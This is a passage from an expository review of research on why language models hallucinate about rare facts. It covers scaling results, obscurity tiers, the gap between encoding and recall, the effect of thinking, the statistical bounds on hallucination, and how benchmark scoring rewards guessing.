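The largest model of known size in the study was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many, to score 0.90 on the rare topic.

The published coefficients give a noticeably lower figure of about 33 trillion parameters. A score of 0.90 requires the sum inside the brackets to be 2.20, so log₁₀ P = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.69) / 1.48, or about 4.52, where P is in billions. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even the most favourable unrounded coefficients would give only about 35 trillion. The estimate is also very sensitive to the coefficient for size. Moving it up or down by its standard error of 0.09, with the others held fixed, gives a range of 18 to 66 trillion. This isn't a proper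 confidence interval, since errors in the coefficients can partly cancel, but neither 33 nor 50 trillion is very reliable. The fit includes no model above 405 billion parameters, so both figures extrapolate by a factor of at least 80.

The formula is already inaccurate at 1.6 trillion parameters. Its prediction of 0.91 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on climate change is almost exactly right, but it predicts 0.56 on rural dropout prevention, where the model scored 0.43. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and such models generally scored lower than the formula predicts.

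The 0.43 may also be a poor guide to how that model handles obscure topics, because it rests on about ten references. Across all 24 topics, the rank correlation between DeepSeek V4 Pro's score and the number of works was 0.02. The median for the 38 models was 0.55, and only Grok 3 had a negative correlation, at −0.04. Smith and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek V4 Pro does well on nearly every topic, so its score has little room to vary with documentation. The study is therefore good evidence that documentation matters for most models, but much weaker evidence that it matters a great deal for the strongest.

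### Seven tiers of obscurity

Single facts allow a test that doesn't depend on how many suitable papers exist. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 short questions to 201 models without search. Many ask when an institution was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on, because a model can't work out such facts by reasoning. Li counts a wrong answer and a refusal alike as zero, so a model's score in each tier is essentially the share of questions it got right. (An answer that places a researcher in the right field but gives no evidence earns half a point.)

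Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six reference models of increasing capability. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if the fourth model answered it correctly and the third did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six models got wrong. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker model had answered correctly where a stronger one had failed.

| Tier | Reference model that answers correctly | A question in the tier | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
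|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | When was the Battle of Hastings? | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | What is a certain networking researcher's field? | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | What is a certain distributed-systems researcher's field? | 7.7 |
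| 7 | None | In which country is Tadekho Hill? | 2.2 |

Li sorted the questions into tiers by which models failed them, so the tiers measure obscurity only indirectly. The date of the Battle of Hastings isn't obscure, but it is in tier 3 because a model with 7 billion parameters got it wrong and one with 32 billion got it right. Small models fail the upper tiers because of how the questions were sorted, so their failures there aren't evidence that documentation matters. The questions about computer scientists provide a partial check. The scientists in tier 3 had a median of 6,859 citations and those in tier 7 had 325, so the tiers do follow documentation to some extent.

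The last column is more informative because it comes from 93 models whose size is public. Across all seven tiers, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Extra size helps little in tier 1, where most models already answer correctly, or in tiers 6 and 7, which are still too hard for most of them. Most of the gains are in the middle tiers, as expected from Smith and colleagues' curve.

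The best models' accuracy drops mainly in tiers 6 and 7. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and 67.4% in tier 6, and the best models scored between 22% and 28% in tier 7. Since the overall score is the plain average of the tiers, GPT-5.5 must have averaged about 97% in tiers 1 to 5, which means it was almost as reliable about the founding of a small town in Maine as about the capital of Norway. Other strong models dropped off sooner. In tier 6, GPT-5 scored 43.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.0% with reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5% without reasoning. Gemini models scored up to 94% in tier 6, but questions were placed in that tier because Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered them correctly. Some of the correct answers in tier 7 were probably lucky guesses, and at least nine of its questions are too easy to belong there.

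Wrong answers need not increase as much as accuracy falls, because a model can abstain. In tiers 5 to 7, Google's smaller Gemma models had conditional hallucination rates of 89% to 97%, while Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%. If two models each got 25% of the tier 7 questions right, one with a conditional rate of 95% would answer about 71% of all the questions wrong, and one with a rate of 11% would answer about 8% wrong. The first premise of the everyday argument, that errors rise with depth, therefore depends on both what a model knows and how its developer trained it to behave when it doesn't know the answer.

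Abstention also makes model versions harder to compare. Without reasoning first, Claude Opus 4.6 got 73.5% of the questions right, Opus 4.7 got 67.6% and Opus 4.8 got 61.9%. The later models declined to answer far more often, so their lower scores probably reflect caution more than lost knowledge.

### Size, not age

Newer models do not seem to be more accurate on rare facts than older models of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month at constant size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult scientific reasoning, models of constant size gained about 2 points a month. This supports the earlier distinction between kinds of depth, because developers have fitted much more reasoning ability into a given number of parameters but apparently not many more facts.

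This finding has held up better than the rest of the paper. Li says an AI agent generated the first version, including the code and questions, in about four days. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) then flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers named someone who shared a name with another researcher. The paper had also used its test scores to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. Removing the bad questions and correcting a scoring error cut its estimate for GPT-5.5 from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC don't trust the lower figure either, but the absence of improvement at constant size held in every variation they tried.

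The figures given here come from Li's revised version, which leaves out 89 faulty questions and no longer deducts points for wrong answers. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters. If closed models follow the same pattern as open ones, much of the rise in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, from 39% to 67% in ten months, came from larger models. Developers of closed models don't publish their sizes, so outsiders can't check this.

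### Famous subjects, obscure details

The amount of text about a subject roughly predicts how accurately a model answers questions about it. Li compared questions that asked for something's name with questions that asked for the year of its founding, and sorted them by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover the subject. From the least to the most prominent subjects, the models' accuracy rose from 30% to 73% on names, but only from 26% to 47% on years. Thousands of documents may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Li suggests that accuracy depends on how many documents state the particular fact a question asks for, in a form that links it to the name in the question.

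Differences between types of subject fit this idea. Models were much more accurate on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and much less accurate on those of towns. Li suggests this is because bibliographies constantly mention journals alongside dates, while a town's founding date tends to appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

In the questions about researchers, models similarly identified those with at least 10,000 citations 59% of the time on average, but those with fewer than 100 only 7% of the time. Citations and the h-index, a common measure of a researcher's output, together explain only about 35% of the variation in how often models recognised someone, and models almost never recognised many highly cited people. Having created widely used software greatly improved recognition, presumably because tutorials and blog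 posts repeat the creator's name. Common names reduced recognition; with citations held constant, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names (22.6% against 44.6%).

Experts can therefore infer little from a field's reputation about how well a chatbot knows the details of that field. Pharmacology is heavily documented, but a particular incubation time may appear in only one old paper. A specialised fact may be quite safe to ask for if every paper in a small field repeats it.

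### Medical codes

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this pattern. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hospital discharge summaries with medical phrases marked, and asked for each phrase's code in SNOMED CT, a catalogue of numbered medical concepts. Between 13.6% and 19.3% of the models' codes did not exist in the current US edition, but the models invented codes barely more often for rare concepts than for common ones. The correlation between a concept's frequency and invented codes was −0.04, so frequency would explain less than 0.2% of the variation.

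Some of the terms for which the models most often invented codes were for routine blood tests, such as the abbreviations for white blood cell count and mean red cell volume. Doctors constantly write these abbreviations, but not the codes. Born and colleagues measured frequency by using software to count concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries. The counts show how often doctors mention a concept, but give almost no information about how often its code appeared in the models' training text. If the code is what needs to be documented, as Li's results suggest, a correlation near zero is not very surprising.

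The study's correlation of −0.04 also covers only codes that don't exist. With the phrases marked, Opus 4.6 gave the correct code 45.3% of the time and a nonexistent one 13.6% of the time, so about 41% of its codes were real but wrong. These errors might well depend more on frequency.

Invented codes were slightly more common for more specific concepts, which sit lower in the catalogue's hierarchy, but the correlation was again very small (0.09). Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used its software to help prepare the test data. They acknowledge that this favours their own system in accuracy comparisons. It matters less when judging whether a code exists, because anyone with the catalogue can check.

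### Mistakes about popular subjects

Documentation can also cause errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The training text often links Obama with Chicago because he worked there, and the model follows that link even when the question is about his birthplace. This differs from naming a random city for someone who rarely appears in the training text.

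Cheang and colleagues measured how often a model's mistakes came from misleading associations with the subject of a statement. They gave LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024, 12,293 statements to complete. They then blocked information about the subject from reaching the later steps of the model's computation and measured how much its predicted answer changed. If a wrong answer depended on the subject more than correct answers did on average, they attributed it to a misleading association. When they sorted the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views, these mistakes rose from 1% of answers in the least viewed group to 14% in the most viewed.

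Correct answers rose as well, from 5% to 52%, so the model still made far fewer mistakes overall about popular subjects. The kind of mistake changes, and people may also run into more mistakes about popular subjects because they ask about them more often. If someone asked this model nine questions about popular subjects for every one about an obscure subject, popular subjects would account for about 43 wrong answers in every 100 questions and obscure ones for about 10. Most of the wrong answers would concern popular subjects, even though the error rate there was only half as high. Current models make far fewer mistakes about popular subjects, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that people use mostly for ordinary questions.

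In real conversations, the most obscure topics have not had the highest error rates. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had people check 800 answers from 25 models and found hallucinations in 31.4% of them. The rate was highest, at 60%, for both maths and number problems and questions about dates and calendars, followed by 42% for questions about AI and machine learning. One model made mistakes working out the price of a bat from the combined price of a bat and a ball. Such questions need hardly any documented facts, so their difficulty lies in reasoning.

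These figures are a poor guide to today's models, because the conversations date from April to August 2023 and mathematics is one of the areas where models have improved most since then. The researchers also defined hallucination broadly. About a third of the hallucinations were answers that conflicted with what the user had asked, such as an introduction to a drug in reply to a question about how to make it. The answers were also split among 24 groups of topics, so each rate is based on only a few dozen answers.

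More recently, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested models with questions designed to mislead them. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked models to choose between the names. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. As the ordinary gradient would predict, models made fewer errors when the scientists were famous. GPT-5.2's error rate with extended reasoning fell from 10.9% to 5.1% when at least one of the two was among the most famous 1%. Models also made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was the better known of the two, so they were not simply picking the more famous name.

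But lack of documentation can't explain all the remaining mistakes. Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, answered both of these simpler questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist. Another set of 500 questions covered everyday decisions, such as whether to tow a trailer to its inspection or walk there without it. Each question contained everything the models needed, but the four models tested still chose wrongly between 3.6% and 36.4% of the time.

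## Facts that are stored but not recalled

When a model gets an obscure fact wrong, the fact may be missing from its parameters, or stored there but not brought out by the question. The user sees the same wrong answer either way. Only more training, a larger model or a web search can supply a missing fact, but a fuller question or time to think might bring out a stored one. Most studies of rare facts count correct answers, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

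*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a paper from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, distinguishes encoding, which means the model's parameters hold a fact in some form, from recall, which means the model can produce an encoded fact when simply asked for it.

### Ten questions about each fact

The team sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts from their opening paragraphs and write questions about them. Filtering left 2,150 facts with ten questions each, a set the team calls WikiProfile. One example is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester.

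Two prompts test whether the model has encoded a fact. The first gives the model the Wikipedia text up to the club's name and has it continue. The second gives it the same passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. The passage is at least 30 words long and doesn't contain the answer. Because the passage resembles the model's training text, these prompts give the model its best chance of producing a fact it has stored.

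Four more questions test the model on the fact without giving it the passage. Two ask where Oasis played their first gig, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and the other in more natural wording. The other two ask the reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Models often answer reversed questions less accurately, which researchers call the reversal curse. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

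Each of 13 models answered every question eight times with thinking (writing out intermediate steps first) and eight times without, producing about 4.5 million answers. A model passed a question if more than half of its answers were correct, not counting refusals and answers too vague to grade. The team counted a fact as encoded if the model passed either of the two encoding questions without thinking, and as known only if it passed all four open questions. For example, if a model completes the passage with "the Boardwalk" but fails when asked which band first played there, the fact counts as encoded but not known.

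The table gives results for five of the models, as shares of all the facts. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled directly, as a share of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 61% |
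| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 6% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34%, respectively. The newest of the 13 models are about a year old, so current models may well do better.

### Popular and rare facts

The team compared popular facts, from the most viewed fifth of the pages, with rare facts, from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points.

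Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and could directly recall 63.3% of those, so it directly knew about 60% of the rare facts overall. Encoding rare facts as often as popular ones would raise that share to only 63%, while recalling them as well as popular ones would raise it to 80%. By this measure, about 86% of the rare facts it couldn't produce directly were already in its parameters.

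Thinking let models trained for it recover 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they hadn't recalled directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. It also narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's gap between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5. Recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

In relative terms, though, thinking helped more with popular facts, recovering 73% of those Gemini 3 Pro had missed, compared with 55% of the rare ones. Before thinking, the model failed on encoded rare facts 2.4 times as often as on popular ones (36.7% against 15.4%). Afterwards it failed about four times as often (16.6% against 4.1%). Someone who asks only about obscure subjects gets more correct answers with thinking switched on, but may notice a wider gap between those subjects and ordinary ones. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because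 the team counted a fact as recalled if the model recalled it either with or without thinking, and models sometimes miss a fact with thinking that they recall without it.

### How thinking might help

Logic can't tell anyone where Oasis first played, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help with such questions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation by switching thinking on and off in the same models. The two papers share some authors, so they aren't fully independent. The researchers used two sets of 1,000 short factual questions, nearly all of which needed only a single fact. Thinking consistently raised the chance that at least one of up to 100 attempts was correct, and in some cases nearly doubled it. They found no sign that it helped more with the few complex questions than with the simple ones.

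The extra text may help by giving the model more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing its thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the filler mattered, but past about 2,000 tokens, more filler made results worse on the first set.

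In a related analysis, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% with its real thinking. If those figures are comparable, meaningless filler gave most of the benefit of real thinking on a single attempt. Real thinking had a larger advantage over filler when the model had many attempts, so the content of the thinking must matter too.

Gekhman and colleagues call the effect of that content factual priming: recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement identifying the tenth king from the list and gave the rest to the model with thinking off, and it again answered correctly. When they gave it filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both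 sets of questions, lists of recalled facts helped considerably more than filler of the same length.

The related facts can also be wrong. When every fact the researchers could check in the thinking was correct, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time on the first set of questions and 71.1% on the second. When at least one was false, those figures fell to 26.4% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, which would explain part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Thinking may therefore add to a model's errors in a specialised field that it recalls only partly.

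Developers can train models to recall better, but the gains so far look small for rare facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded models for reasoning their way to correct trivia answers. Performance rose by 9.9% on the trivia questions but by only 0.6% on SimpleQA, a much harder set. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to write out linking facts, and then to answer directly. The models also received a few related facts, with the answer removed. On PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects, the older model's accuracy with reasoning rose from 17.8% to 21.2%. The newer one, Qwen3 8B, which already had a thinking mode, went from 22.3% to 22.5%. Models this small probably haven't stored many of the answers, so training them to recall better may not help much.

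### How much of the gap is real

The scoring rule in WikiProfile makes the gap between encoding and recall look wider than it is. A model needs to pass only one of two questions to count as having encoded a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage. It would appear to encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴), which is close to the results for the best models. The same rule would shrink differences in encoding between popular and rare facts and magnify differences in recall.

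This example exaggerates the problem, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. Scoring each direction separately gives a fairer comparison. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. So it missed about 17% of encoded facts on direct questions, roughly half the 35% it missed under the full rule. Someone who asks only direct questions, such as where Oasis first played, will encounter recall failures less often than the headline figures suggest.

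Random variation in the answers doesn't explain the rest. Encoding stayed close to saturation in the best models even when the team required more than 99% of graded answers to be correct, meaning all eight. Models also did worse on open questions in the reverse direction, but not on the multiple-choice versions. A model that picks Oasis from a list but can't produce the name unaided has presumably stored some link between the band and the club.

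The passage might also give the answer away, so that a model could complete it correctly without having stored the fact. The team tried to prevent this by rejecting predictable answers, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg, and kept only 36% of the candidates at that stage. One passage they kept names three founding members of the Scottish band Love and Money and stops just before the bassist, Bobby Paterson, whose name can't be deduced from the text. Gemma 3 1B received the same passages and had encoded only 14% of the facts, so most of the answers can't be easy to guess. But a larger model guesses better, so the true share of encoded facts could be somewhat below 95%.

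Completing a passage is also a weak form of knowledge. A model may have memorised a sentence as a sequence of words without forming a link between the band and the club that it can use elsewhere. It is reasonable to call such a fact "stored", but the word implies that the model can use the fact more widely than the test can show.

### From Wikipedia to research literature

Wikipedia facts are shallow by a specialist's standard. The team chose facts that models were likely to have encoded so that it could measure encoding even in small models. The rare facts come from the opening paragraphs of less-visited pages, but developers tend to favour Wikipedia as training text, however few people read a page. An incubation time that appears only in a 1974 paper has none of these advantages. The finding that the best models encode 95–98% of facts therefore can't be extended to research literature,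 and the team warns that its results may not hold for other kinds of text.

A version of the test for specialists would be to give a model the methods section of a paper, cut off just before the incubation time, and see whether it supplies the number. If it couldn't, thinking would be unlikely to help.

Li's seven tiers of questions include facts that are more obscure, but Li didn't test whether models had encoded them. In 30 comparisons of a model with and without thinking, thinking raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points. It helped most in tiers 3 and 4 and not at all in tier 7. Some models also improved on the obscure facts in tiers 5 and 6. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy in tier 6 rose from 16.5% to 46.4% with thinking, so it had probably stored many facts that it couldn't recall directly. The lack of any gain in tier 7 would make sense if models mostly hadn't stored those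 facts.

### Recall and limited capacity

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that further improvement may come less from larger models than from better use of what models already store. This seems to conflict with the evidence that accuracy on rare facts rises with model size, partly because the studies sample different facts. A model can be large enough to store nearly everything in Wikipedia's opening paragraphs but too small to store most of the research literature.

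Larger models also seem to be better at recalling the facts they have encoded. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of encoded facts that were recalled directly rose from 6% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 24%, 37% and 47% in those with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The team argues from the same models that scaling doesn't necessarily improve access to stored facts, because recall failures became more common as the models grew. But the larger models had encoded more facts, so there were more that they could fail to recall.

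Smith and colleagues' work suggests why. In their account, a fact's signal has to overcome interference from other facts, and that interference depends partly on how many facts are competing at that moment. A passage about Oasis's early days in Manchester could strengthen the signal and rule out many competitors, so the model would recall a faintly stored fact only when given the passage. Recalling related facts while thinking could work the same way. A larger model would have less interference to begin with and would need less help.

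If this is right, encoding and recall are matters of degree, and limited capacity can cause recall failures as well as missing facts. Neither paper tested this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that models need more help recalling rare facts than popular ones, even when they have encoded both.

Experts could have an advantage, because adding relevant context to a question may help a model recall what it has stored. A microbiologist can mention the strain, the laboratory and the purpose of the experiment, which a novice wouldn't know to include. However, the WikiProfile team took its context passages from the source article and didn't test whether context that users write themselves works as well. Polishing the phrasing of a question probably achieves little, since the team found no significant difference between Wikipedia-like and natural wording across 104 comparisons.

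## Guessing when knowledge is partial

A gap in a model's knowledge becomes a hallucination only if the model answers anyway. A chatbot that never learned an incubation time, or can't recall it, could say it doesn't know. One explanation for why models so often guess instead is that training on text makes a new model state facts it has no basis for, and the usual tests then reward it for continuing to guess.

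### Facts missing from the training text

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied what they call arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which no one can infer from a rule or pattern.

No training text contains every birthday, but a statistical method called the Good-Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how many are missing. It relies on the idea that if many facts have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet. Suppose the text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. The method then estimates a 20% chance that the next birthday anyone writes down belongs to someone whose birthday isn't in the text.

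A model trained to imitate text that mentions people's birthdays will state birthdays about as often as people do, including ones it has never seen. Each unseen birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all the model's statements about them will be false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) concludes that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a newly trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The once-seen facts are used only to estimate the number of unseen ones, and the model may well remember the once-seen birthdays correctly.

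The exact result has some correction terms. Let s be the number of facts seen exactly once divided by N, the number of training examples. For birthdays, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 20% and δ = 0, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a billion guarantee about 19%. The bound can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above s.

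### Recognising and generating

The 2025 paper derives this bound from a more general link between generating statements and recognising valid ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones, picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. If there are E plausible falsehoods, one counts the model as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. With V valid statements,

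error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − V/E − δ

The model can fail the recognition test in two ways, and both lead it to generate falsehoods. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/E and will generate it at least that often. Rejecting true statements also leads to falsehoods if the model is calibrated, because the statements below the threshold then together receive about as much probability as they have in real text. Only a few of these statements are true, and each has a probability below the threshold, so most of the total goes to false ones.

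New models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but they do invent dates such as birthdays, which don't follow such patterns.

### What the proof assumes

The birthday bound requires that the training text contain no false statements, that each fact have a single wording and be independent of the others, and that people's questions follow the same distribution as the text. False training text and unfamiliar questions would probably raise the error rate. But few specialised facts are as arbitrary as birthdays. A microbiologist who knows how fast an organism grows can rule out most incubation times, and a model that has learned how growth rate relates to incubation time will guess better than chance.

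Calibration is the assumption that matters most for chatbots. Pretraining, the initial training on text, tends to produce it, because if scaling a whole group of probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, training will usually have already scaled them. Later training can undo it. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

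The bound therefore applies to newly pretrained models and not to the chatbots people use, despite the title of the 2023 paper. A program that had a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but its output would be a poor imitation of human text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) infers from the bound that the long tail of the training text drives hallucinations, but only if the model is sufficiently well calibrated.

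Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models far simpler than chatbots. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which is why the bound allows the false-record rate to be lower than the share of records seen once.

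Miao and Kearns then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about those facts. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. They also tried it on larger language models given extra training on biographies, and across their tests it helped significantly in six of eight configurations. The results support the idea that making a model less calibrated can reduce its false statements, but they reveal little about how large the effect would be in a chatbot.

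The theory also leaves out many of the errors described so far. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent references, because most publications appear several times online, in catalogues and on their authors' pages. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, which fits the finding by Smith and colleagues that larger models invent fewer references. The bound also doesn't cover facts that a model has stored but can't recall. In those cases too, the model could abstain, so something else must explain why it doesn't.

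### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess scores 0.1 points on average. If each wrong answer loses one point, the same guess scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and the model does better by abstaining.

If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses c points, and a blank scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). A tester who wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above t should therefore deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error.

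| Cost of an error | Answer only above | Average score at 10% confidence | At 60% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 point | 50% | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 points | 75% | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 points | 90% | −8.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(For a threshold of 75%, Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 points, but their own formula gives 3.)

AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 50% confident. The half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues considered would lower that threshold to one third. Such penalties are unusual. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below a mediocre answer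 containing a hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to deduct points for errors and to state the confidence threshold in the instructions. They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't be enough if developers still compete on hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

Guessing certainly raises scores on such tests, but it is less certain that chatbots guess for this reason, because the paper doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. Conditional hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience also vary widely, which shows that developers facing much the same benchmarks have made very different choices.

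How confident a model should be before it guesses depends on the user. Suppose a right answer saves a microbiologist an hour, and a wrong one takes 15 minutes to spot. A guess is then worth having at any confidence above 20%, because a wrong answer loses only a quarter of the time that a right one saves. The threshold should be far higher for a novice who would build a week's work on a wrong number. Experts may therefore have more use for a model's guesses than novices do, as long as the model marks them as guesses.

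### When a model knows a little

A confidence threshold works only if the model can judge its own confidence, which may be hardest when it has some relevant knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know", while one that has some knowledge of Māori must judge whether it is enough to answer the question.

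*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark made up mostly of longer conversations, but a small part of it is a relevant experiment with 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. The groups on geography, history and science mixed extremely obscure facts with invented ones. Art and research papers each had separate groups for real but little-known works and for works that don't exist, so the two can be compared directly.

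The little-known artworks came from local galleries, and the little-known papers had fewer than 50 citations. One question was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another was about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, a work that doesn't exist. Within each field, questions about real and invented works used the same templates, so differences in wording can't easily explain the results.

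In both fields, the models hallucinated more about the real works and abstained more about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a little-known work often leaves some trace in training, while an invented one leaves no consistent trace. They call this a "dangerous middle zone", where the model has learned enough for a guess to have some chance of being right. The scoring argument fits this explanation, because on a test without penalties a guess can earn a point only if the work exists.

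The evidence is thin. The comparison uses only 200 of the 350 questions, and the invented titles may have been recognizable as fake for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. The experiment also had no group of famous works, so evidence that familiar subjects are safer than little-known ones has to come from other studies. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning switched on, especially about little-known works, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

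### Do models treat rare and invented things alike?

Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones, which seems to conflict with this result. They asked eight models about invented terms and names, rare concepts that appeared at most 15 times in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens of text, and common concepts that appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, type of concept and type of question, the abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts and 0.322 with those for common ones.

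These correlations show that the rates rise and fall together, but not that they are equal. If every model abstained exactly 30 percentage points less often on rare concepts than on invented ones, the correlation would be 1. Part of the observed correlations probably reflects general caution, since a model trained to decline readily will decline on both kinds of concept. A higher abstention rate on invented works is therefore compatible with Jung and Gonen's result.

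Their other results suggest that models often fail to use their ability to recognise invented terms. With little reasoning, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B treated invented terms as real 4% of the time when asked whether they existed, but 55% of the time when asked what they meant. Kalai and colleagues' theory sets a minimum error rate for models that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones, whereas this model could often tell that a term was invented and still answered as if it were real.

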